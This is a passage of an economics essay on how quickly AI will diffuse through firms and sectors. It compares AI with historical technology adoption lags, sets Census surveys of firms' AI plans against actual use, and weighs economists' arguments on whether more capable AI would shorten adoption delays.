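Official statistics may miss some of the work that moves away from incumbents. When a patient asks a free chatbot about a rash instead of seeing a doctor, measured output falls by the price of a visit, even if the patient is just as well off. A GDP forecast could therefore be too high for medicine even if AI does as much of the work as the forecaster expected.

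### How long earlier technologies took

A five-year delay is short compared with the time most technologies have taken to spread. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers the spread of 15 technologies to 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, though they adopted newer technologies sooner.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, applied similar methods to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The averages for some of the technologies were:

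| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Adoption lags have shortened. Fink and colleagues put the average at 50 years before 1950 and 15 years since 2000, and the two technologies in their data invented after 2000 had even shorter lags. In rich countries, a technology invented a century later arrived in about half the time. But solar power and electric cars show that a recent invention can still take decades. The estimates are also rough, since only 57% of the combinations of country and technology gave results plausible and precise enough to use.

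These lags run from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. By that measure, AI has already arrived in the United States, and the success argument is about what happens after arrival. The 4G figure is a particularly poor guide because it measures how many people live within range of a network. A few phone companies can build a network, but widespread use of AI in law would require thousands of firms to change how they work.

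*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, by Comin and Martí Mestieri, separates a technology's arrival in a country from how intensively the country uses it. Fink and colleagues made the same distinction and found that developing countries used the average technology only 53% as intensively as rich ones. Among technologies invented before 1990, newer ones arrived sooner, but the gap in intensity of use was wider for them.

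People have taken up AI much faster than they did earlier technologies. Personal computers took about 20 years from their mass-market launch in 1981 to reach most American homes. The internet took around five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. These figures come from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, which sells AI.

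Narayanan and Kapoor reject such comparisons for ignoring how much people use each technology and what it costs to start. Computers were expensive, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. Their main example, which Steve Newman quotes in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, is that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. There is therefore strong evidence that people try new technologies sooner than they used to, but only weak evidence that organisations rebuild their work around them any faster.

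### Firms' plans and what they did

Six-month forecasts are much easier to check than ten-year forecasts. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Highfill and Samuels's *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares the two sets of answers from 2023 to 2026. Businesses at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently about as fast as they had expected.

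Businesses' predictions of AI use were within two percentage points of actual use on average, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. An error of that size is small when 20% of businesses use AI but large when only about 4% do, as in late 2023. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, TechInformed reports.

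Later plans were much more accurate. Allen found that about 9% of businesses planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and use had reached about that level by the end of June. In the last quarter of 2025, over 20% expected to use it, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. About 17% or 18% were already using AI at the end of 2025, so a forecaster who assumed no change would have been too low by three or four percentage points.

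Since then, firms seem to have adopted AI slightly faster than they planned. In surveys up to early May 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau found that 20% to 23% of businesses expected to use AI within six months. By early October, 24.6% were using it.

In late 2025, finance and professional services firms also underestimated how quickly they would adopt AI, although the success argument predicts delay in these sectors. They might still have fallen behind their plans for redesigning work, which the survey question does not cover.

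Accurate totals can also hide mistakes by individual firms. Suppose 20 of 100 firms plan to use AI, but five of them never start and six others start without having planned to. The survey then finds 21 users, one more than planned, although 11 firms were wrong about whether they would use AI. These mistakes matter little to a forecast for the whole economy, but they would mislead an investor choosing between firms.

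Firms' hopes for what AI will do are a poorer guide than their plans to use it. Highfill and Samuels also compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI between 2016 and 2018 with later results in the same industries. Productivity later grew relatively faster where firms had wanted AI to expand their range of goods or services. But labour's contribution to output did not fall by a statistically significant amount where firms had wanted to automate work. The industry data were coarse, so some firms may have achieved their aims without the researchers detecting it.

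Yotzov and colleagues report that executives expect AI to raise output at their firms by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over three years. Employees expect AI to raise employment by 0.5%, so at least one group must be wrong about the direction. Pethokoukis (2026) reports in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying* that a Federal Reserve paper concluded AI had so far played little or no part in the recent upturn in American productivity growth.

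### Whether better AI would shorten the delay

The example assumes that the delay stays the same however capable AI becomes. People who expect slow diffusion mostly accept this assumption, while those who disagree think sufficiently capable AI would remove the obstacles to its own adoption.

Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, is optimistic about the technology but expects it to raise economic growth by only about half a percentage point a year, which he calls "very much a guess". One reason is that much of the economy consists of inefficient sectors that governments run or subsidise, such as universities. These sectors also tend to take up a larger share of the economy as other things get cheaper. If this happened in the example, the slow sectors would grow beyond 17% of output and the delay would lower the forecast by more.

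Cowen also argues that the more productive AI becomes, the more the remaining human steps hold it back. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, regulators would still have to approve them. In some work, the weakest participant determines the quality of the result. If AI does nine of a task's ten steps perfectly and a person does the last one correctly 80% of the time, the task succeeds 80% of the time. A better model cannot raise that rate unless it takes over the last step or helps the person do it.

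Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They argue that developers need feedback from real use to make AI reliable, and that organisations never write down much of what they know. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. They also write in AI as Normal Technology that AI's social effects in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if AI stops improving. Their criticism of overconfidence applies to predictions of slow change as much as to predictions of rapid change.

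The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He calls slow diffusion a "cope", an excuse for not admitting that current models lack the abilities most jobs need. He argues that an AI that could learn like a person would spread very quickly, because it could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes. He also quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who says that skilled and enterprising immigrants join the economy immediately and that human-level AI could do whatever they do. Patel is therefore moderately pessimistic about AI's economic effects in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term.

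Comparing AI to immigrants works well for a software company but poorly for law and medicine. Even a highly skilled foreign-trained surgeon usually has to pass exams and repeat years of training before operating in the United States. An AI that learned as well as a person could still face similar rules. But it might help an existing law firm work out how to reorganise, which would reduce the time its lawyers spend on the change.

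In the past, firms needed skilled workers to figure out how to use a new technology. The economist Anton Korinek suggested to Appel and colleagues that AI might now do some of that work itself. Anthropic's data on business customers contain evidence for both faster and slower adoption. The tasks these customers used AI for most tended to cost more than the rarer ones, which suggests that businesses care more about what a model can do than about its price. But complex tasks required firms to give the model a lot of background information, and Appel and colleagues warn that collecting it may require expensive changes to firms' data systems.

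Newman suggests two further replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. AI might adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas firms had to redesign jobs around earlier technologies. And even if most firms hesitate, a few bold start-ups or lightly regulated countries might adopt AI quickly and outcompete the rest. That could happen without incumbents changing their minds, but only if their clients leave them.

*Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) describes a survey last spring of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public, in which about 80% of each group thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like the world of 2026. Patel's view could also fit that answer if AI that learns like a person arrives later.

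AI adoption may be speeding up. In the Census figures, the share of businesses using AI rose by 2.2 percentage points in the 24 weeks to early May 2026 and by 5.1 points in the next 22 weeks. A logistic curve with a constant rate would have split the total rise about evenly between the two periods. Better models could explain the change, but so could software companies adding AI to products that businesses already owned. The period is also short, and the result often moves by a point from one survey to the next for no clear reason.

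If better AI speeds up adoption, incumbents' reluctance could reduce output by much less. Suppose the three sectors would reach the midpoint of adoption in year 13, but in year 6 a new kind of AI agent doubles the adoption rate from 0.5 to 1. They would then reach the midpoint in the middle of year 9, and the shortfall in year 10 would fall from 0.93% of total output to 0.18%. A forecaster would need to predict when such an agent will arrive, so errors about AI's capabilities would also make the economic forecast wrong. If licences and clients' habits determine how fast firms adopt AI, as Cowen's argument implies, the midpoint would stay near year 13, and knowing when the agent will arrive would hardly improve the forecast.
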